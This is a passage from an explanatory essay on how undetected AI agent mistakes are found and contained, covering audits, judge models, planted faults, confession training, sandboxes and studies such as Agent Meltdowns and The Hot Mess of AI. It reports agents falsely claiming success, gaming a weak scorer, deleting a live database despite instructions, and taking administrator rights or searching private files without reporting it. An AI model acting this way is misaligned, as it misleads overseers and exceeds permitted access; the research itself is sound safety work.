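When an airline's AI agent tells a customer that it has refunded a ticket, the conversation doesn't show whether the refund exists, but the database does. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight families of models. In 1,730 of them, the database ended up in the wrong state. The agent still claimed success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of the failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. A customer who can see that the phone still doesn't work probably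 stops the agent from declaring success. However, the telecom tasks may have differed in other ways, and Advani doesn't claim to have isolated the cause.

Having another model read the conversation was a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani tried five models as judges, with several prompts, and none scored an AUROC above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. It also found four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best judge when both flagged the same number of conversations. But a developer can train such a classifier only after checking many conversations against the database. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better.

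Sometimes an agent has evidence of its mistake but doesn't use it. In *RUIBench* (2026), coding agents controlled robots and claimed the task was complete at the end of many failed attempts, 82.1% of them for Claude Code and 70.9% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A later check that used only the final camera images the agents had received identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

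An agent's own tests are also weak evidence. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built software in stages, each checked by hidden tests. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing, only 52.7% passed the hidden tests.

A comparison with the records can still miss harm if it covers too little. *OpenApps* (2025) gives the example of an agent that buys the right flight but also sends the user's credit card details to a third party. A check of the flight booking alone would miss the leak. OpenApps therefore compares the complete state of its simulated apps with the intended result. This is practical in a simulation but much harder in a company with hundreds of connected systems.

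The comparison can also use the wrong record. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that released a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version.

### Rules that must always hold

Some errors break a rule that should hold whatever the task was. In a car rental system, for example, every reservation must belong to an existing customer, and no car can have two renters at once. A program can easily test such rules every night without a record of what any agent was asked to do.

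Wu used a rule of this kind to catch jobs that nobody had added to the schedule. A program compares the list of jobs that should run with the jobs the computer has scheduled. At first the program also corrected the differences it found, but a bug made it add the same duplicate entry three times. Wu then limited audits to observing, without making corrections.

A mistake can satisfy every rule. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong customer and all of that customer's reservations, every remaining reservation still belongs to an existing customer.

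### Auditing actions that raised no alarm

A random audit can find errors that no rule covers, because a person examines the actions themselves. It also gives an estimate of how common undetected errors are. If a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen actions that raised no alarm and finds 3 wrong, the best estimate of the error rate for all such actions is 3%.

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 sessions from a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. This gave them 435 usable reports of agents describing their work. They compared each report with the record of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). With a sample of this size, the true share in the collection is probably between 33% and 42%. An unsupported claim may be true, and many false ones do little harm, so the 37.2% figure isn't the share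 of reports that hid a harmful mistake.

Random audits work less well when errors are rare. The hypothetical agent in the first section took about 9,860 actions that raised no alarm, and ten of them were wrong. A reviewer who examined 300 of these actions at random would have a 74% chance of picking none of the ten. If the reviewer also mistakenly marked 1% of correct actions as errors, the audit would report about three errors that weren't real.

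A developer can learn more from the same effort by auditing risky actions more often. Suppose reviewers examine every deletion and find four errors, then examine one in ten of the other actions and find one error. That one error represents about ten, so the estimated total is 14. This method works only if the developer records each action's chance of being chosen for review.

An automatic auditor can widen the search. Yang and colleagues built one from GPT-6 Astra and a list of the ways agents' reports go wrong, and it found 87.0% of the claims that their human audit had marked as unfaithful. The same model found only 59.7% when simply asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. Of the claims the auditor flagged, 90.9% were unfaithful according to the human audit. The test could not reveal errors that both the auditor and the people missed.

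### How little a small sample settles

The 17% miss rate of Anthropic's classifier came from 9 misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a rate of 14.3% from 300 cases, nearly six times as many as Anthropic had, and the interval is still eight percentage points wide, from 10.8% to 18.8%.

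An audit that finds no errors doesn't establish that there are none. If each action has a probability *p* of being wrong, the probability that *n* audited actions are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Audited actions, all correct | Highest plausible error rate | Errors this would allow in 10,000 actions |
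|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10 |

At five minutes per action, auditing 3,000 actions would take 250 hours. For an action that could destroy a company, even a mistake rate of 0.1% may be too high, and no practical audit could rule it out.

These limits account only for chance in a random sample. Anthropic's 52 actions were not a random sample, so the miss rate among all overeager actions could lie outside the interval. Errors also tend to cluster. If an agent misunderstands its task, fifty wrong actions in one session may come from one mistake, and counting them separately would make the estimate look too precise. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem when comparing their auditor with the simpler prompt by grouping the claims by report when they calculated the uncertainty.

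Test conditions may also differ from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a revision made six days after publication, cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### User reports and near misses

Users notice some errors when they use the result. Yang and colleagues studied how agents' reports go wrong by collecting 297 cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. In 69.3% of the claims they could classify, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. This share may be high partly because users can discover such errors by running the program. They are less likely to notice when an agent fixes a fault but gives the wrong cause for it.

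These reports require little from the developer but take up users' time. Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though half the cases took less than about six minutes.

A developer can also set aside time to look at the product as a user would. Wu spent 30 minutes a week reading the assistant's messages, with a rule against writing code during that time, and reports that this kept finding more silent failures than the automatic checks did.

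A near miss is an error that luck or a late check stopped before it did harm. It is informative because every earlier check had missed it. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers stopped six dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed. A developer who knew only about those six would have known that the classifier missed some commands but badly underestimated how many, since it missed 116 in total.

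Warnings that nobody acted on are also worth reviewing. In at least 43 of the 300 failed pieces of work examined for *Built on Broken Assumptions*, a test that failed in the final grading had also appeared in the agent's own test output, and was still failing the last time it appeared there. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed 45 failed tasks and found three in which the agent had seen the discrepancy and explained it away, for example by blaming its own testing code. Searching old records for failed tests that an agent never resolved would take little effort and might find mistakes that are still doing harm.

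### Planting known faults

None of these methods shows directly how many errors remain. Software engineers have long estimated this by planting known faults in a program and counting how many of them reviewers find.

Suppose a developer plants 50 faults in an agent's work. The reviewers, who don't know which faults are planted, find 40 of them and also find 12 real ones. They found 80% of the planted faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the 12 are also 80% of the total:

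real faults ≈ real faults found × planted ÷ planted found = 12 × 50 ÷ 40 = 15

About three real faults therefore remain, though chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. Finding 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 67% to 89%, which would leave roughly two to six real faults.

The assumption that real and planted faults are equally easy to find matters more, and it usually makes the estimate too low. People plant faults they can think of, which tend to be the kinds reviewers look for. If the reviewers found only 40% of the real faults, there would be 30 real faults in total and 18 would still be undetected. The self-correction research described earlier suggests that the difference in difficulty can be large, since small models recovered from far fewer real errors than planted ones, even when both appeared to come from a user.

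A second check that uses different information can replace planted faults. The developer treats the errors that one check caught as if they were planted, and counts how many the other check also caught. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some fish and counting the marked ones in a later catch.

Anthropic's study of permission prompts can be used to test this method, because Anthropic planted all 1,053 dangerous commands and so knew the true total. The classifier blocked 937, and the testers stopped 137 of those, or 14.6%. If the testers stopped the same share of all dangerous commands, the 143 they stopped would imply a total of about 978. The two checks caught 943 different commands between them, so by this estimate both missed about 35, but they actually missed 110. The estimate was too low because commands that were hard for the classifier to recognise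 tended to be hard for the testers too.

The estimate would be better if the two checks had different weaknesses. For example, a check of the database and a review of the conversation share fewer weaknesses than two models reading the same conversation. The second check also needs to look at the right part of the record. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues that a check that reads only an agent's last message can miss harm from an earlier step.

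### Breaking something on purpose

Planted faults can also show whether a particular check works at all. After adding each guard to the personal assistant, Wu deliberately caused the fault it was meant to detect, confirmed that the guard raised an alarm, and undid the damage.

This practice exposed the 67 checks that had been running on empty text. The program that ran the checks looked for their code under one label, but these 67 stored it under another, so the program ran nothing and recorded a pass. This went on for months, until Wu tested a new guard with a deliberate fault and no alarm was raised. The practice also exposed guards that could never fail because they searched the code for a certain phrase and found it in their own text.

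Wu also tried 16 acts of sabotage on the whole system, ten that repeated known incidents and six aimed at suspected gaps. The guards missed some at first. Wu then improved the guards, and they caught all 16. This shows that Wu closed the gaps these tests found, but it is little evidence about gaps that nobody suspected.

The audit of 15 past incidents described earlier had the same limit. None of the incidents were fully prevented beforehand, but 87% were at least half blocked from recurring. Wu concludes that such audits stop old failures from returning but do not predict new ones. Likewise, a deliberately introduced fault tests a guard only against a failure that the tester has already imagined.

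### Asking the model to report its own faults

A developer can also ask the model what went wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to add a confession after its answer. The confession lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and mentions any doubts. During training, a separate model scored the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault never lowered the reward for the answer.

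OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the chance that it broke its instructions and then did not confess was 4.4%. That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The miss rate is the share of failures that the model left unconfessed, so it depends on how often the model failed. It would be 22% if the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, and 7% if it did so in 60%.

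*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method should work because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a lie that the scoring model will believe. In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words. It learned to fool a weak scoring model by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The same weak model scored the confessions, but they still became more accurate during training, and the model being trained eventually confessed to nearly all such failures.

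The model could easily admit to the false word counts because it had deliberately added them, but it has no such knowledge of an undetected mistake. OpenAI found that nearly all the failures to confess happened when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Writing a confession makes the model look at its answer again, and it may notice something new, but this second look has the same weaknesses as any other review of its own work. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer its developers' questions honestly and still not reveal problems they didn't know to ask about.

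*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to report factual errors in their answers to simple questions also revealed hidden goals in other tests. Its own method puts an honest reviewer in a separate add-on that is switched off while the model writes its answer, so training the reviewer can't affect the answer. Neither method gives the model the facts it lacked when it made a mistake.

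Admissions can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the number of errors. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) retrained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times by the same procedure, which rewarded correct solutions but not admissions of failure. Across the 20 runs, the model solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but admitted 26% to 90% of its failures. Tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers could change the admission rate this much. If a company retrained its model and admissions fell by half, the model might be making as many mistakes as before. Training that rewards honesty directly, as OpenAI's did, may give steadier results, but Feng and colleagues did not test OpenAI's method.

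An agent's report is much more reliable when it admits a problem than when it claims success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with the record of their work and found nine that the record did not support, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Developers can therefore usually believe an agent that reports a problem and focus on checking those that report none.

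A model can explain its mistakes in detail and still have poor judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed writers' ages and then explained their errors, and the model that described its own bias most fluently was also the most biased.

### What incident collections can show

Public collections of AI incidents gather cases from many organisations. They can show that a kind of failure happens, how it unfolds and which checks it got past. Developers can also use the cases as ideas for planted faults.

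Incident reports can't show how often AI agents make mistakes, because nobody knows how many actions the agents took or how many incidents went unreported. If reports triple in a year, agents may have become less reliable, more people may be using them, or journalists may be paying more attention.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), produced for the data-security vendor Cyera, is the largest recent count. It draws on 7,246 public records from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers, news reports and online forums. Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and sorted the records, and Halamish and Tokarev then reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 verified cases relevant to businesses from September 2023 to May 2026. In 188 of these, an AI system did direct harm without an outside attacker.

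Cyera sells protection against such incidents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The categories in the analysis add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither 344 nor 188. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Greater use of these agents could explain the rise even if the error rate did not change.

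The breakdown probably also reflects which mistakes people notice. It includes 65 deletions but only 23 silent failures, such as invented records that passed as real data. A missing database is hard to overlook, but a wrong figure in a report may never make it into a collection of incidents. Halamish and Tokarev think leaked data and excessive permissions are heavily underreported.

Collections can also repeat each other's errors. Cyera's account of the PocketOS deletion and the OECD's summary both report lost data, although the data was later recovered. Two entries based on the same early news reports don't confirm each other.

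Better reports would make these collections more useful for studying undetected mistakes. Wu suggests that every incident report should record how long the failure went undetected and who noticed it. With enough such reports, researchers could see which checks find which kinds of mistake, and how long it takes for someone to notice the mistakes that the checks miss.

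## What keeps undetected mistakes from doing harm, and is ordinary safety engineering enough?

A developer can reduce the harm from undetected mistakes either by letting fewer of them through or by making each one less damaging. The formula from the first section extends to cover both:

expected loss per action = rate of errors × miss rate × average loss per undetected mistake

If the checks miss 10% of errors, cutting the average loss per missed error to a twentieth helps as much as improving the checks until they miss only 0.5%. Limiting the damage may also be easier, since it works even if nobody recognises the mistake.

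### DeepMind's four remedies

Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of ability or information, so their main remedy is to make AI systems more capable. Greater ability would probably prevent errors such as advising people to put glue on pizza. It helps less when the system lacks a fact, unless the system detects the gap and requests the information. Splitting a task into nested parts can create such gaps, because an AI system working on one part may not have the overall goals and limits. Shah and colleagues compare this to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where upper management did not take concerns raised at lower levels seriously enough.

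Greater ability may also do little to stop an agent from planning a harmful step toward a harmless goal. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer and uses their written reasoning to separate such planned steps from ordinary errors, such as clicking on the wrong item. It attributes only the errors to limited ability.

Shah and colleagues also recommend keeping AI systems out of situations with extreme stakes. They think few settings exist where a handful of actions could cause severe harm without an adversary involved, so a ban would rule out few uses of AI. For example, the leaders of the US and China have affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a ban would do little to protect a small company's database, which matters enormously to the company but to hardly anyone else.

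Developers can also deploy a system in stages, as makers of self-driving cars do, and move to higher stakes as they find and fix problems. But a stage reveals only the mistakes that somebody notices, and OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update with a small number of users revealed nothing wrong. A stage without incidents also can't rule out rare mistakes. A serious mistake in one of every 1,000 car trips might not show up in a trial of a few hundred trips, but it would mean many accidents a day across a large city.

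The remaining remedy is a shield, a system that verifies that an action is safe before the AI system carries it out.

### What information a shield needs

Shah and colleagues cite an AI system for cooling data centres that used a shield, among other protections, to stay within safe operating limits. The following example is invented. A server room is at 24°C and must stay below 27°C. To save power, the AI system proposes to switch off a cooling unit for ten minutes. Without the unit, the room warms by 0.25°C a minute, and the unit takes another five minutes to restart. The shield calculates the peak temperature:

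24 + 0.25 × (10 + 5) = 27.75°C

This is above the limit, so the shield rejects the action. If its designers had forgotten to include the restart time, the shield would have calculated 26.5°C and approved it.

The shield therefore needs a definition of harm, a correct reading of the current situation and a way to predict the action's effects. An error in any of these can let a mistake through. Suppose the AI system proposes a five-minute pause instead. The shield calculates a peak of 26.5°C and approves the pause, but if a faulty sensor reads one degree too low, the room will reach 27.5°C.

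A shield against harmful deletions could follow a simple rule, such as never deleting a storage volume that a running service uses. That rule would probably have saved PocketOS's database, and it doesn't depend on what the user meant. But it needs an up-to-date record of which services use which volumes. It would also block someone from deliberately deleting an old database until they disconnect the service that uses it.

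Claude Code's approval classifier does a similar job by judging each action instead of calculating the result. It can account for harms that nobody has written a precise rule for, but it makes errors of judgement. A fixed rule catches everything it covers if its information is right, but it misses everything else. Fixed rules therefore suit temperatures and storage volumes better than harms such as bad advice to a customer.

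### Containing a mistake that every check missed

Suppose an online shop has 50,000 customer accounts, and its owner asks an agent to delete the test accounts, of which there are 200. The agent assumes that any account without an order in the past two years is a test account. It selects 12,000 accounts, nearly all of which belong to real customers, and no check reacts. The shop can still limit the damage in several ways:

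| Measure | What happens | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent's key can delete only accounts labelled as tests, so the database refuses the rest | Nothing, if the labels are right |
| Separate test and live systems | The agent deletes the accounts from a copy of the database | The time it takes to make a new copy |
| A limit on changes | The database accepts no more than 500 deletions a day | Up to 500 accounts |
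| Delayed deletion | The accounts are unavailable but stay in the database for 14 days, and customers complain that they can't log in | Some customers' access for a day or so |
| Backups stored apart | The owner restores last night's copy from another provider, where the agent's key doesn't work | Everything customers did since last night, plus the hours it takes to restore |
| Stopping when uncertain | The agent wonders why there are so many test accounts and asks the owner | Nothing, if the agent has doubts |

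If the limit of 500 applied to each command rather than each day, the agent could delete all 12,000 accounts with 24 commands. A separate test system helps only if someone looks at the result before repeating the clean-up on the live system. In this case, the owner would see 38,000 accounts left in the copy instead of the expected 49,800.

Stopping when uncertain is the least reliable measure, because an agent that is confident in its mistake has no reason to stop. But some stops don't have to depend on the agent's judgement. For example, if the owner says in advance that there are about 200 test accounts, the database can reject any command that would delete more than 400.

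Delayed deletion and backups help only if someone notices the mistake in time. Customers who can't log in will complain quickly, but a wrong postal address might stay in the database for months. An error in Wu's personal assistant went unnoticed for 60 days. If a shop keeps its backups for 30 days and takes that long to notice an error, every backup it still has will contain the error.

Backups can't undo some kinds of harm, such as a leaked list of passwords or an email that customers have already read. For these, the shop has to rely on measures that apply before the agent acts, such as narrow permissions or an hourly limit on how many emails it can send.

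A backup can also disappear along with the data if both are in the same volume, as happened at PocketOS.

### Etzioni's case for limits outside the model

In the GeekWire opinion piece about the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni calls for "bounded autonomy", in which developers restrict what an agent can access, regardless of its goals. People would set the limits in advance, and software that the model doesn't control would enforce them. He compares such a limit to a household circuit breaker, which cuts the power regardless of what caused the surge.

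Etzioni thinks training alone can't keep undetected mistakes from doing harm. If agents perform several million tasks a day and behave as intended in 99.9% of them, they still go wrong thousands of times.

He also distinguishes a limit from an instruction. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but the network gave them access. In a bounded system, the connection would not exist. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar case, in which a Replit coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

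The comparison with a circuit breaker is imperfect because a breaker measures only the current, and electricians know how much current a wire can carry. No single quantity separates a harmful deletion from a useful one, so an agent can do damage while staying inside its limits. People can also make mistakes when they build the limits, as Anthropic and the firm that built its tests did. Someone therefore has to test the boundary itself, for example by trying to connect to an outside website from inside it.

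Etzioni concedes that limits make AI systems somewhat less useful. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave its agents internet access because it could not otherwise measure what they could do. It now says such access needs a justification.

Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic describes its sandbox for Claude Code as safe but high-maintenance. Developers have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. People may remove a limit that gets in the way too often. Users of Claude Code often turn off its permission checks, so a looser limit may protect them better than a strict one if they leave it on.

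### Are AI mistakes like human mistakes?

All the containment measures in the shop example would work just as well against a careless employee. Shah and colleagues argue that safety engineering in general "should be similarly effective for averting AI mistakes as for human mistakes". They also consider severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, so they leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper.

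By severe harm they mean incidents that significantly harm humanity, so the loss of one company's database doesn't count. They point out that existing practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, but they acknowledge that this is partly because they define severe harm so narrowly.

They see two settings where a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm. One is scientific research, where an AI system might unknowingly develop a dangerous technology. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. If scientists had not already warned of the risks, an AI system might have created such organisms without realising they were dangerous. The other setting is military use, where competition could lead countries to deploy AI despite the danger.

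Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, doubt that existing safeguards are enough. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, and someone who makes one calculus error will usually make more. They also make more mistakes when tired or distracted, and they often know when they are out of their depth. According to Schneier and Sanders, a language model's errors are spread more evenly across subjects, and the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. A company using a model for a business problem can't assume the model understands money just because it can explain what makes a product profitable.

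Later research supports the point about confidence better than the point about clustering. Models are often overconfident and can repeat a wrong answer every time. But Kalai and colleagues showed why errors should be common on facts that appear rarely in the training text, and Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer. Both results suggest that errors do cluster, though not always where a person would expect. For example, a supervisor might expect a model to catch simple arithmetic errors, but one model in *Self-Correction Bench* did not correct 1 + 1 = 3 in its own reply.

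Schneier and Sanders also note similarities between AI and human mistakes. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, just as they alter people's answers in opinion polls. Some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, and people may too.

Whether an existing safeguard works for AI probably depends on how it protects against human mistakes. Schneier and Sanders mention that casinos rotate their dealers, who make more mistakes after doing the same job for too long. Rotation would be pointless for a model, which doesn't get tired. Hospital staff count surgical instruments after an operation, which reveals a missing instrument no matter who left it behind. Safeguards that check the result or limit the damage should therefore work well for AI, but those that predict when someone will make a mistake may not.

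Schneier and Sanders also suggest safeguards that people would not tolerate if used on them, such as asking the same question many times in slightly different ways and combining the answers. They want developers to penalise models more for unintelligible mistakes during training, so that the remaining mistakes look more human and existing safeguards are more likely to catch them.

Safety engineering also relies on numbers that are hard to obtain for AI. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To prove that rate by testing alone, an aircraft maker would need about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years for one plane. Engineers instead calculate the risk from how often individual parts fail and whether those failures are independent. Nobody can do the same for a language model,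 because its errors don't come from separate parts with known failure rates.

### What speed and copying change

Suppose a company has 1,000 clerks, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading a certain rule on a given day. If their errors are independent, the company gets one such error a day on average and hardly ever more than five. Now suppose the company replaces them with 1,000 copies of one model, and every copy misreads the rule in an unusual situation that arises on one day in 1,000. The average is still one error a day, but all 1,000 errors happen on the same day.

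A company that can easily correct five errors may be unable to correct 1,000 at once. Copies of one model can all make the same mistake at the same time, so they can overwhelm a safeguard that works well for people, even if the model makes no more mistakes than people did. A widely used model may also repeat the same action in thousands of places, which weakens DeepMind's argument that few settings allow a small number of actions to cause severe harm.

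Speed has a similar effect. If an agent performs one action per second and a person needs ten minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent, it will have performed 600 actions. Etzioni points out that stock markets face the same problem and use automatic circuit breakers. A daily limit on deletions, as in the shop example, also gives people time to react.

One safety advantage of copying a model is that a developer who fixes a fault can update every copy at once, while a manager has to retrain each clerk separately.

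The danger from copies depends on how consistent a model's errors are. If a model makes a different error each time it runs, its copies will rarely all make the same one.

### The Hot Mess of AI

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent. They had models attempt the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

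error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how much the results differ from each other. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

For coding tasks, the error depends on which tests the model's code fails. If it fails a test in a share *q* of its runs, the error on that test is *q*, which splits into a bias² of *q*² and a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). The table applies this to three invented agents with two tests each:

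| Agent | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average failures per run | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always fails | Never fails | 1 | 0% |
| B | Fails half the time | Fails half the time | 1 | 50% |
| C | Fails 1% of the time | Fails 1% of the time | 0.02 | 99% |

Agents A and B fail equally often, but only A fails the same way every time. Agent C is by far the most reliable, and its rare failures are almost entirely inconsistent.

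Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about the models' attitudes to safety. In every setting, errors were less consistent on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Longer tasks tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much less consistent but about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model that wavers between two answers may take longer and also be more likely to give a different answer next time.

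As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

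Combining several attempts reduced only inconsistent errors. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. They note that combining attempts is often impractical for an agent, which usually can't undo its actions and try again. Delayed deletion and backups make some actions reversible, so the agent or its user can make a second attempt.

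Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a wrong goal. They think developers should worry relatively more about accidentally training a model towards the wrong goal, which would produce consistent errors.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post about the research, objects that this measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, even though it hardly ever fails. The measure has the same problem with Agent C in the table. If an agent becomes more reliable by the same proportion on every test, its error-incoherence goes up.

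The post also argues that coherence stayed the same or increased in most of the experiments on model size, and that the results provide almost no evidence about far more capable systems. In the experiment with a mathematical function, the small models made consistent errors because they lacked ability, so those errors are poor evidence about models with wrong goals.

One of the researchers replied that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and the incoherence of errors as inconsistent, and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding.

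A consistent error is also not necessarily evidence of a wrong goal. A power-grid system that has no information about a faulty line will overload it every time, and so will every copy of the system. For preventing mistakes, the measure is most useful for choosing a remedy, since consistent errors need new information or a limit imposed from outside the system.

### Do more capable agents cause fewer accidents?

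Shah and colleagues' main remedy works only if greater ability makes accidents rarer without making them correspondingly worse. Rabanser and colleagues offer a way to measure both:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. If one agent commits minor violations in 10% of tasks and another commits serious ones in 2.5%, both score 0.975. The combined score can't show whether violations have become less frequent or more serious, so a developer has to examine frequency and severity separately. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

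One study of 15 models released over two years found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. It measured reliability by whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes and gives a realistic estimate of its chance of success. An agent can therefore complete more tasks than its predecessor and still be almost as hard to predict.

High ability also doesn't prevent harmful side effects. On the tasks in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), leading coding agents completed more than 95% of the work on average, but did so without causing unintended harm only 37% of the time. The benchmark is designed to find cases where an agent succeeds at a harmless task but does damage along the way, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

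Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, studied how agents respond to ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a web page that won't load. They simulated seven such errors in 2,000 runs, with no attacker involved. In 64.9% of the runs, the agent did something unsafe that they rated medium or high severity, such as getting around access controls or searching through unrelated private files. Half of these cases did not appear in the agent's report to the user. Having the models think harder did not reduce the behaviour.

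In one trial run, an agent running on GPT-5.2 could not find a text file on a researcher's website, so it searched the researcher's public code repositories and read every text file in them. One file contained a published AI safety test that included requests for help with making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the episode eventually involved the university's administration and campus security.

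Jha and colleagues conclude that more capable models are generally more creative at overcoming obstacles but less safe when they have to judge whether to continue. The comparison between models is rough because most combinations of model and agent system had only 84 runs with errors, so chance alone could easily move a rate of 65% by ten percentage points. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, two newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Claude Mythos 5.

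None of these studies measures how the damage per accident changes as models become more capable. The damage also depends on what people allow the agent to do, and they may give more access to an agent they have come to trust. If an agent makes half as many mistakes but has access to ten times as much data, the expected damage could rise fivefold.

The software around a model can also greatly affect how it behaves. In one of Jha and colleagues' scenarios, an agent had to summarise a file it had no permission to read, on a computer where it could take administrator rights without a password. All the agents ran on GPT-5, but one agent system gave itself those rights in 14 of 18 runs, while two others did so in 1 of 18. Requiring a password would have blocked that route for all of them.
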